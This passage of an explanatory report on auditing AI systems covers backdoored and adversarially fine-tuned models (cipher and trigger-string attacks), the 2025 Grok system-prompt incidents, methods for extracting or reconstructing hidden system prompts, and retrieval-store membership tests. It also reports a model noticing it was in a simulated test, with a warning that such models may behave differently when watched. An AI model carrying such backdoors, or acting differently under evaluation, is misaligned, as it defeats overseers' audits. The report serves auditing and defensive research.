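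More varied fine-tuning data also make tampering harder to detect. The ordinary examples in the main experiment came from 20 tasks. When the researchers retrained 12 of the tampered models with ordinary examples from 40 or 100 tasks, the harmless changes pushed the tampered task out of the top three, and the number of correct reports fell from 8 to at most 2. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to 8 but more than tripled the compute needed to generate answers.

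If the model is closed, the auditor depends on the company to keep serving the earlier version. Without that version, she might still compare the suspect model with other systems whose training data she knows, though this would help her infer what its training data was about more than find a behaviour.

### What reading the training data adds

When a company lets customers fine-tune its models, the customer may be the one hiding something. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent that inspects fine-tuning jobs before the model goes into use. It can query the model before and after fine-tuning and read the training examples the customer uploaded. An outside auditor of a hidden fine-tune almost never has those examples, so the agent's main result doesn't apply to outside audits.

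The researchers tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models. Eight came from published attacks that remove a model's safety training, and five were benign. The attacks were hard to spot because content filters passed the training data and most of the models behaved well on ordinary safety tests. In one attack, the customer trains the model to converse in a cipher and later uses the cipher to make harmful requests. In another, the model misbehaves only when a particular string appears in the prompt.

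The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits per model and set the threshold so that 1% of audits of benign models would raise a false alarm.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Queries and training data | 20.3% | 0.788 |
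| The same, plus a safety test it could adapt to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

With queries alone, the agent detected attacks about as often as it raised false alarms. The cipher shows why seeing the training data helped so much. After reading three of the training examples, the agent worked out the cipher and sent both models an encoded harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one answered in the same cipher. Without the examples, the agent would have had no reason to write in cipher, and the fine-tuned model would have refused harmful questions asked in plain text.

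The fully equipped agent's 56.2% detection rate is fragile. It was measured at a 1% false-positive rate, which allows one false alarm across 100 audits of benign models (five models, 20 audits each). If the threshold is high enough to exclude that false alarm, the detection rate falls to 6.2%. Running ten audits and having another agent review them all was more reliable. With only queries and training data, this method detected 49.4% of attacks without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for single audits. Some false alarms were partly justified, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful questions, though not very coherently.

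### Whether queries are enough

Before any of these experiments, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that serious audits need more than queries, mainly because a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss behaviour that depends on an unusual one. As with two-sample tests, queries can show that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there is none. Black-box access also prevents an auditor from studying the parts of a system separately, such as the model and the filter that screens its answers. A company that knows the test questions can also adjust its answers to them and leave the fault in place.

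They ask for two kinds of additional access. White-box access includes the model's weights, its internal activations and permission to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, code, training data and the company's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what queries can do. It argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because querying a system yields concrete evidence about that specific system and shows how it behaves in use. It leaves open when an auditor needs more access. The two papers agree that an auditor must at least be able to query the system, but they disagree about how often that is enough.

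On narrow behaviours, the experiments support Casper and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits missed a narrow trained loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served, and even then detection rates were low. Egler and colleagues' agent did no better than chance when it could only query the model, but much better once it could read the training data. This result is the strongest evidence here for outside-the-box access.

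The evidence on white-box access is less favourable. In AuditBench, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those trained on documents with supervised concealment, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the KTO models. Sun and colleagues also tried to find the tampered task from the models' internal states. Comparing hidden states put it in the top three for 25 of 108 models, and comparing attention outputs did so for 29. With token probabilities, they had managed 73. They found the task in all 108 from internal signals only when they could also use clean models, including one fine-tuned on that same task. An auditor who doesn't know the task would be unlikely to have such a model.

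These results tell us more about the particular tools tested than about the value of access to the weights. An auditor who has the weights can also use every black-box method, so the extra access hurts her only if it distracts her, as honesty steering distracted the AuditBench agent. That agent was also a small model that had trouble turning evidence into hypotheses. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the scaffolding around a tool matters as much as the access it provides, though they add that this may change as agents become more capable. They cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

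Success rates on planted behaviours also don't show whether an audit can establish that a model has no hidden behaviour, which is what matters most to a regulator. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can do no more than collect conversations in which it didn't. Access to the activations would let her check whether the model represents the user's politics internally, and finding no trace would be better evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

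Permission to fine-tune may turn out to be the most useful addition. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect model briefly on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small, random share of its parameters. Their hypothesis is that a model which already has the behaviour in some hidden form will start to display it openly after less training than one that doesn't. They measure this by a ratio:

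R = (behaviour score after training a share p of the parameters) / (score after training all of them)

An earlier large-scale search on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it never ran, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. If the share of trained parameters is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

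The researchers also built five pairs of models that differed only in whether they had a hidden behaviour. Ten prompting attacks, each with 100 answers per model, could not distinguish the models in any pair, while limited fine-tuning distinguished them in all five. Fine-tuning on examples merely related to the planted behaviours also separated seven AuditBench models from the Qwen3 14B model they came from. But Kane and colleagues had picked those seven because they displayed their behaviours clearly, so the method may do worse on subtler behaviours.

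The auditor no longer has to guess the prompt, but she must still guess the behaviour because she needs examples of it to train on. She also needs the company's cooperation. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run such procedures without copying the weights, either through an interface or in secure rooms on the company's premises, similar to on-site inspections of nuclear facilities. Some companies already sell fine-tuning through an interface that keeps the weights hidden, and Kane and colleagues think this kind of interface could be adapted for audits. They have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

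## The Grok system prompt incidents of 2025

Outside auditors rarely learn what a company actually changed. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an exception. It replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X, and three times in 2025 xAI confirmed that a change to Grok's instructions had altered those replies.

### February: sources to ignore

Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, a user asked Grok 3 to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and demanded that it show its instructions. Al-Sibai reports in *Get Grokked* that its output included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots and explained that the line came from the part of the prompt dealing with search results, in a post that Latin Times reproduces.

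Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change on 23 February. He said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). It is unclear how long the line had been there. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately leaves its system prompts open for users to see. According to The Decoder (2025), the prompt nevertheless included an instruction not to show the prompt to users, which Babuschkin called a precaution against Grok including it in answers by accident.

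Someone reading only Grok's answers might never have noticed this change. A reply about misinformation that doesn't mention Musk looks ordinary, and the line had no obvious relevance to most other subjects.

### May: one subject in every reply

The second change was obvious from Grok's replies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that on Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering innocuous questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa and continued for several hours.

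xAI posted an explanation on Thursday night. In the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the company dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and called it an unauthorized modification of the bot's prompt. It described the instruction only as one that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it didn't name the person responsible. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reports.

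Grok also generated an answer that week expressing skepticism about the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. According to The Decoder, xAI did not make clear whether the same change had caused that answer.

### July: old instructions return

By July the public could read the prompts. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The new instructions also told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users were already complaining of a rightward tilt by the morning of 8 July, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote about the change in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

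That day Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. The bot's account stopped posting that evening, but users could still talk to Grok privately.

In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, xAI said the fault began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to code outside the public prompt brought back a set of outdated instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, these stayed live for 16 hours, which would be until about 3 p.m. the next day. Anyone reading the public prompt would have blamed its new line about political incorrectness instead.

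xAI says it found the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a prompt and checking whether the behaviour stops. Suppose a bot gives extremist replies to 30% of a set of test posts. If the figure falls to 4% without line A and to 29% without line B, then A is the main cause. The procedure can mislead when either line is enough by itself, because removing just one then changes nothing, so a careful investigator also removes lines in combination.

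The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI blamed. They were "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering, and an instruction to reply "just like a human". Together they made Grok echo other users' extremist posts, which would explain how they could have such an effect without mentioning Hitler. An auditor who asked Grok neutral questions in a private chat might therefore well have seen nothing wrong.

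xAI's statement gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how clearly the ablation separated these lines from the public one. A week later xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. That fits its claim that the public line was not the main culprit, but it is weak evidence, since the company had changed other code in the meantime.

### Odd answers, repeated text and confirmation

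Strange answers can show that something is wrong and sometimes help narrow down the cause. In May, Grok raised the same subject whatever the question was, which suggested that the cause was the system prompt or the weights rather than retrieved passages. The behaviour also began and ended within a day, which fits a prompt edit better than retraining, since editing a prompt takes minutes and retraining takes far longer. A changed prompt was therefore the best guess, but the answers did not prove it, because a company can also switch adapters or return to an older model quickly.

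Text that the model repeats on request can be much more specific. In February, Grok gave the wording of the instruction before xAI had said anything. But a language model has no separate record of its instructions. It generates likely text, which may be a copy of a prompt in its input or a believable invention.

When a user asks a chatbot whether its owner ordered it to discuss South Africa, the question itself can also suggest the answer. Neowin reported that in May Grok allegedly said it had been instructed to address the topic. This turned out to be roughly right, but Grok could have produced the statement from users' accusations alone.

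Grok's explanations of its own behavior may be weak evidence of its instructions. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes a reporter asking Grok about its change of tone. Grok answered that xAI had taken steps to make it politically neutral after criticism of its progressive-leaning replies. That answer could equally be a paraphrase of a real instruction or a summary of news stories about Grok.

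Even an exact copy of the prompt from one conversation can lack instructions used in others. The February line belonged to the part of the prompt that handled search results, so it might not have appeared in a conversation where Grok never searched. An auditor can gain some confidence that the text was copied rather than invented by asking for it in several fresh conversations, without hinting at the content, and checking that the wording stays the same, since invented wording tends to vary.

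xAI could inspect its own system, so its confirmation settled whether the prompt had changed. The confirmation is weaker evidence about who changed it and why. In February and May, xAI blamed an unnamed person acting without permission. Outsiders could not check this explanation, which also protected the company's reputation.

### Running the same questions under old prompts

GitHub keeps a dated history of each file, so publishing the prompts there let outsiders compare successive versions. The GitHub page of the company, now called SpaceXAI, still lists a public repository of prompts for the chat assistant and the bot on X.

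Without such a history, researchers can record a change in a model's answers but have few possible causes to test. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) surveyed 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using more than 12,000 questions. Answers changed abruptly on particular dates, even for offline models with deterministic settings, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. Some of these changes coincided with version updates, and others had no visible cause.

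With two published prompts, s₁ and s₂, a tester can put the same question x to the same model under each and compare

P_W(y | s₁, x) with P_W(y | s₂, x)

The weights W are the same on both sides, so if the tester also keeps the search and sampling settings the same, any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the prompt.

The New York Times ran a test of this kind in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its programming interface, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had previously used. WUSF (2025) reports that the study covered thousands of answers, which suggests that the reporters asked each question many times under each prompt.

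When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the 16 May prompt, citing a lack of neutral statistics. Under the 6 July prompt, in which xAI asked for politically incorrect answers, it associated the left with more violent incidents. When asked how many genders there are, Grok answered "potentially infinite" under the 8 July version and two under the 11 July version, after xAI had told it not to trust mainstream media blindly.

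Overall, the 11 July version gave answers further to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. That share is limited evidence that the prompts had an effect, because about half of the answers would move right if every answer shifted left or right by chance. At least 28 of the 41 would have to move in the same direction to make chance an unlikely explanation at the 5% level. The reversals on particular questions are stronger evidence, provided they recurred when the reporters repeated the question.

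Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers on social issues had moved further left. The prompt had therefore not shifted answers on every subject in the direction Musk wanted, probably because the training data favored left-leaning answers.

The Times also tested Unprompted Grok, a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison amounts to an ablation of the whole prompt and is the best evidence in the test that the slant came from xAI's instructions.

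### What a published prompt leaves open

The public can't be sure that the prompts xAI publishes are the complete prompts in use, and in July they weren't. Willison searched the history of the published prompts and did not find the line about offending people that xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts. He also criticized the company for updating the repository by hand and suggested publishing each new prompt there automatically when it goes live. Automatic publication would prevent omissions caused by forgetting to update the repository, but it would not cover instructions added by another piece of code, as the July ones were.

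A rerun also can't show what caused a past shift in the live bot, only that a prompt can change the answers of the model being tested. The bot on X may have run on different weights at the time, and it read users' posts that an API test leaves out. xAI introduced Grok 4 in the same week as the July incident, so any comparison of the bot's replies from before and after that week would involve two models as well as two prompts.

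Musk's public promises to fix particular answers also don't reveal the mechanism. When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, the answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, WUSF reports. The timing strongly suggests that someone intervened, but either an edited system prompt or a quick fine-tune could produce that change overnight.

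The same difficulty affects a Washington Post test from 2026. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave exclusively left-leaning answers 40% of the time but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's. The article infers that someone deliberately intervened on that subject, which may be true, but the answers alone don't show how they did it.

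An auditor can learn more by combining the two approaches. She could put the same questions to the live bot and to the API model with the published prompt added, then compare the answers with a two-sample test. If the answers differ, something other than the published prompt is affecting them, whether other instructions, different weights or retrieved posts. If they match, the published prompt probably explains most of the bot's behavior on those questions.

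### The extra tokens of October 2026

A study from October 2026 found that even a request with no system prompt can contain hidden text. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol which candidate a voter should choose in each of 479 American elections. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times per election. Among the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%), and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%).

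*AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), reports that each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra input tokens, even though the researchers had added no system prompt. They could neither read nor remove these tokens, which are enough for several hundred words of English. From the count, they could tell only that the text existed and its approximate length. It might contain political instructions, or only a technical description of the search tool. The hidden text also casts some doubt on earlier comparisons with an "unprompted" Grok, though the Times tested an older model.

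Parikh then turned search off for 30 of the elections and supplied the candidates' names. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, while GPT-6.1 Sol still picked Democrats in 24. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights" and that Grok's came from its search terms and sources. In a run on all 479 elections, Grok refused on all three tries in 441, and GPT did so in 43.

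The models differed strikingly, but the test changed two things at once, because the original question had included no names. The result also doesn't rule out the hidden text as a cause. An instruction about which sources to trust would have an effect only when Grok searched, like the one in February, so turning off search would remove that effect. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to reconstruct the unseen text or persuade the company to publish it.

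## Reconstructing the text of a hidden system prompt

To rerun a chatbot under its own instructions, a tester has to know them. xAI published most of Grok's instructions, and users got the February line by asking the bot for it. Many companies keep their prompts secret and tell the model not to repeat them. Prompt inversion infers the hidden text from its effect on the model's ordinary output, so it doesn't require the model to quote its instructions.

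### Why the output carries information about the prompt

A language model calculates the probability of each token from everything in its input, so a different system prompt usually changes the probabilities, if only slightly. Suppose the bank's chatbot would rank the bank's own savings account first in 50% of answers under a neutral prompt and in 62% under a promotional one. An auditor collects 100 answers, and 62 of them rank the bank's account first. The promotional prompt makes this result more likely than the neutral one does by a factor of

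(0.62 / 0.50)⁶² × (0.38 / 0.50)³⁸ ≈ 18

A single answer would have told her almost nothing.

In practice she doesn't have just two candidates. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt s, given answers y_i to questions x_i, is proportional to

P(s) × Π_i P_W(y_i | s, x_i)

where P(s) is how common such a prompt was to begin with. Nobody can compute this for every possible text, so researchers train a second model, called an inverter, on many known prompts and the outputs they produce. The inverter also picks up from its examples what prompts usually look like, and where the output gives no clue, it fills in something typical.

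Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, measured how far into a text a single word still affects a model's next-token probabilities. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. Far from the swapped word, the probabilities of likely tokens had barely changed, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones. The model almost never writes those unlikely tokens, so a person reading its text would hardly ever see them.

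### Inversion from token probabilities

Morris and colleagues gathered 2.33 million user and system prompts. They gave them to Llama 2 7B and its chat version and recorded the probability of each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary being the first token of the answer. To recover the prompts from these probabilities, they used T5, a language model with 222 million weights. They split the 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 pieces and converted each piece into a vector that T5 could take as input in place of a word. T5 then generated an attempted reconstruction of the prompt, up to 64 tokens long.

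They scored the guesses in several ways. Exact match is the share of prompts that the inverter reproduced token for token. Token F1 measures overlap:

F1 = 2 × (tokens in common) / (tokens in the reconstruction + tokens in the original)

Cosine similarity compares the two texts' embeddings, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, which is meant to indicate the same meaning even if the words differ.

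For the chat model, the inverter recovered 23.4% of the prompts exactly, with an average token F1 of 75.8% and a cosine similarity of 0.936. The researchers also tried 20 requests designed to make the model repeat its prompt, but none produced an exact copy from the chat model, and the best had an F1 of 32.9%. The inverter's mistakes tended to be in names. For example, it turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into a similar question about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

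The method needs nearly the whole next-token distribution, and removing even part of it made the reconstructions poor. An auditor who can only set logit biases and see the most likely token needs about 512,000 queries per prompt to recover 32,000 probabilities at 16-bit precision. An inverter also performs worse on models it wasn't trained on. The F1 of the inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat fell to 43.6% on the 13-billion-parameter version.

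### Inversion from ordinary answers

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used only text instead of probabilities. They took 30,000 of the same prompts, sampled 64 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, and trained T5 to produce the prompt from the 64 answers. T5 processes each answer separately before combining them, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than the square of that number. Training took four hours on one graphics card.

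The inverter recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly, with an F1 of 79.5%. These scores roughly match the earlier method's, though the inverter used only 1.3% as many training prompts and had much less access to the model. Increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 barely improved the results.

Those were hidden user prompts, where the inverter has to recover the whole input. Zhang and colleagues knew of no large public collection of system prompts to train on, so they had GPT-3.5 write about 26,000 from the names and descriptions of real GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT. They asked each simulated chatbot for 16 sentences describing itself, 16 questions a user could ask it, 16 situations in which it would be useful, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT. A company that screens for suspicious queries would have no reason to block these requests.

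The last column of the table shows the share of reconstructions that GPT-4o rated as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the original prompt.

| System prompts | Cosine similarity | Token F1 | Judged similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5, like the training set | 0.981 | 73.8% | 99.0% |
| From real GPTs | 0.899 | 37.6% | 65.5% |
| Public collection of role-play prompts | 0.839 | 28.8% | 77.2% |

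An auditor should expect results like those in the lower rows, since a company's prompt is unlikely to resemble 25,000 texts that one model wrote following one recipe. The inverter also writes about 200 tokens regardless of the original's length, so it must leave out much of a long prompt. It reduced prompts averaging 433 tokens to 204.

### More steps and single answers

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, returned to probabilities but recorded them for many successive tokens. Parts of a prompt may not affect the answer until later on, often because the model paraphrases its instructions as it answers. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only when the answer reached "fear".

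Because the model's outputs lie in a subspace, an auditor needs to record only a small share of the vocabulary's log-probabilities at each step. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number per step from 100,277 to about 4,600. The auditor could record 21 steps with fewer log-probabilities than the older method needs for one.

The table compares the methods on hidden user prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat.

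| What the inverter receives | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one token (2023) | 23.4% | 75.8% |
| 64 sampled answers (2024) | 21.1% | 79.5% |
| Probabilities for 64 successive tokens (2025) | 51.1% | 88.9% |

The improvement was smaller on newer models and on system prompts. For Llama 3 Instruct, the best exact match was 32.6%. For system prompts to Llama 2 Chat, the F1 was 38.3% on the role-play collection and 34.1% on real GPTs. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples from each set raised these scores to 50.7% and 43.7%. Nazir and colleagues suspect that chat models' training discourages them from revealing system prompts. They believe that training the inverter on a large, diverse collection of real system prompts could greatly improve the results.

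*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) proposes using the target model to generate the reconstruction. This requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one text answer to reconstruct a prompt. It trains a model from scratch to generate text backwards, first on text generated by the target model and then on 400 prompts with their answers. Given a reversed answer, the trained model continues backwards to generate the prompt.

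On 100 short user prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, they report an exact match of 64.8% and a token F1 of 63.6%. By the usual definitions, the average F1 can't be lower than the exact match rate, because every exact match has an F1 of 100%. They must have calculated at least one of the measures differently, so their figures can't be compared with those in the table. In their own comparison, a retrained version of Zhang and colleagues' method had a much lower exact match (25.4%) but a slightly higher cosine similarity.

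### How a good score can hide a missing sentence

Suppose the bank's hidden prompt is the first text below, and two inverters produce the others. Each word counts as one token.

| Text | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| Original: You help bank customers choose savings accounts. Answer politely and briefly. Always rank our own account first. | |
| A: You help bank customers choose savings accounts. Answer politely and briefly. Explain the options clearly. | 69% |
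| B: Assist people at a bank who want to save. Be courteous and short. Always rank our own account first. | 44% |

The original prompt has 17 words. Reconstruction A has 15 words and shares 11 with the original, so its F1 is 22/32. Reconstruction B has 19 words and shares only 8, so its F1 is 16/36. B scores lower even though it keeps the one sentence that would interest a regulator, which A omits. Exact match is zero for both, and cosine similarity would probably be high for both, because all three texts are about helping a bank's customers save.

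Cosine similarity can be high even when a reconstruction fails. When Morris and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few examples and asked it to guess prompts from the most likely tokens, its guesses had an F1 of only 25.4% but a cosine similarity of 0.793. Zhang and colleagues used the same embedding model, so their score of 0.839 on role-play prompts is weaker evidence of accurate reconstruction than it seems. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting the measure because nearly every method scored high on it.

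Reconstructions of real prompts omit rules in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested, among others, a prompt for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. It limited the assistant to software topics, required short and impersonal answers, and told it to avoid content that violates copyright. The reconstruction described a helpful coding assistant at length but left out all of these rules. The four questions may be part of the reason, since they cover what a chatbot is for and not what it refuses to do.

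Conditional instructions are even harder to recover. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a futurist. An auditor who didn't use that keyword would recover only the historian instructions.

Directly questioning the model can work better, but the scores have the same weakness. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that AI agents extracted a prompt from Grok 4.1 Fast with a semantic similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI published. The extracted text included the original's "maximal truthfulness" principle and details of xAI's subscriptions, but a score of 0.89 doesn't show whether the text included every instruction about sources or politicians.

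### Testing a candidate prompt

If the auditor has access to the same model, she can place the candidate text in its system prompt, ask this copy and the live chatbot the same questions, and compare the answers with a two-sample test. The questions should be new, because an inverter that worked from the chatbot's self-descriptions may well have produced a prompt that reproduces them and little else.

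She can also run the candidate with and without the sentence she suspects. Suppose the live chatbot ranks the bank's account first in 240 of 400 answers, the copy with the sentence does so in 236, and the copy without it does so in 148. Chance could easily explain the live chatbot's gap of 4 from the first copy, but not its gap of 92 from the second. This is good evidence that something in the live system has the same effect as that sentence. The cause could still be a fine-tune, although a fine-tuned system would be less likely to also match the candidate on many unrelated questions.

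Agreement supports a candidate prompt only if the test had enough power to reject a wrong one. With 400 answers from each side and a 5% significance threshold, the test would detect a difference between rates of 60% and 57% only about 14% of the time. A test about savings would also miss an extra rule on mortgages.

Matching outputs do not establish the wording of a hidden prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that an input built to reproduce a model's outputs need not resemble the original at all. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues, according to Suhail and colleagues' summary, that different inputs lead to different internal states, from which the exact input can be recovered. But an outsider sees only the output text, and two prompts can lead to text she cannot tell apart.

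A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because something other than the prompt may have caused it. If the endpoint reports how many input tokens it processed, as Grok's did in the October 2026 election study, the auditor can at least check whether the candidate prompt is about the right length.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested a looser comparison, designed for prompt owners who suspect that someone has copied their work. For each question k, they average the embeddings of three answers from each system and compute

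δ_k = cos(original, suspect) − cos(original, unrelated)

where "unrelated" is a system with a different prompt from the same field. If the similarities are 0.91 and 0.84, δ is 0.07, and the question counts as a vote for copying. With 25 questions, a majority decides.

When both systems ran on the same model, the ROC AUC was 0.876. Across different models it averaged 0.725, so the test is much weaker for an auditor who doesn't know which model the bank uses. The copies in the experiment were all paraphrases, so a positive result cannot establish the original prompt's exact wording. The test could also be positive for reconstruction A, since its answers would probably be closer to the original's answers than an unrelated banking prompt's would be.

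Each question produced a correct vote 78.6% of the time. If the votes are independent, a majority vote over 25 questions would identify a copied prompt more than 99.9% of the time. But if an unrelated prompt is equally likely to produce a vote either way, a simple majority would wrongly flag it as a copy half the time. Requiring at least 18 of the 25 votes lowers the false-positive rate to about 2%, but also lowers the share of copies detected to about 85%.

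The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. The prompt explained 42.9% of the variation in answers to school mathematics problems, where the model shows its reasoning, but only 1.7% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, where most questions have one standard answer. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend questions on which the original and unrelated prompts produce very different answers. Choosing questions this way raised the AUC on held-out MMLU questions from 0.878 to 0.980. The method is also easy to evade on short answers. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single sentence asking for a formal tone lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547.

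### The message above the developer's own in GPT-5

Even a developer who wrote the system prompt may not know everything that comes before a user's question. On 15 August 2025, Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt, and got the right answer. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, he got the same date in French. A model with fixed weights can't know today's date, so the date must have been in the input. Willison (2025) concluded in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that OpenAI adds its own message, which the developer's instructions don't replace.

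Willison also published a longer text that another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted. It begins with the date, describes the model as "an AI assistant accessed via an API", and sets a "desired oververbosity" of 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate. When he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity, it answered about 3 out of 10. This matches the extracted text, but "about 3" is also a natural guess for a model that tends to be concise. Asking about a made-up setting as well would have shown how readily GPT-5 invents such numbers.

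A developer on OpenAI's forum quoted the same opening in the thread *TO OPENAI*, and an instruction to avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless explicitly requested. He complained that the message outranked developers' own instructions and interfered with formatting and scheduling. His copy has the same date as Hughes's, so the two may not be independent.

*You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, a post about tests at the company Andon Labs, provides further evidence for the date. In those tests, GPT-5 mini noticed that a simulated date in August 2026 conflicted with its "system date" of 17 September 2025. The post warns that the model can tell from the conflict that it is in a simulation, and that models may behave differently when they know this. The evidence that a hidden message contains the date is therefore strong, but its exact wording is less certain because neither Willison's post nor the forum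 thread includes a confirmation from OpenAI.

A message like this complicates reconstruction because an instruction to avoid tables could come from the bank or from OpenAI. The auditor can tell which by running the API model with an empty system prompt and seeing which behaviors remain. When she tests a candidate prompt, both systems should include OpenAI's message if the bank uses the same API, but she should query them on the same day so that the date matches too.

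## Testing whether a known document is in a retrieval store

A publisher who suspects that a chatbot is searching its archive has the text of every article but doesn't know whether a given article is in the chatbot's document store. It can use membership inference to find out. Researchers long studied this technique mainly for training data. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on RAG systems, the target has shifted to document stores as these systems have spread.

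Most of this research treats the test as an attack, because it could reveal that a hospital's system holds a certain patient's record. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, 2024) notes that the test could also help a document's owner prove unauthorized use in court.

It is easier to test whether a document is in a retrieval store than whether it was in a model's training data. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cite analyses which found that membership tests on a language model's training data are typically ineffective. But a RAG system puts the document's text into the model's input whenever its search retrieves the document.

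The test works only if the search finds the document and the answer then shows it. Take a question about one of the document's details. Let r be the probability that the search finds the document if it is in the store, a the probability of a correct answer when the model has the document in its input, and b the probability of a correct answer when it doesn't. Then

P(correct | in the store) = r·a + (1 − r)·b

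P(correct | not in the store) = b

The difference, r(a − b), is zero if the search never finds the document (r = 0) or if the model answers just as well without it (a = b).

### Asking whether the text is there

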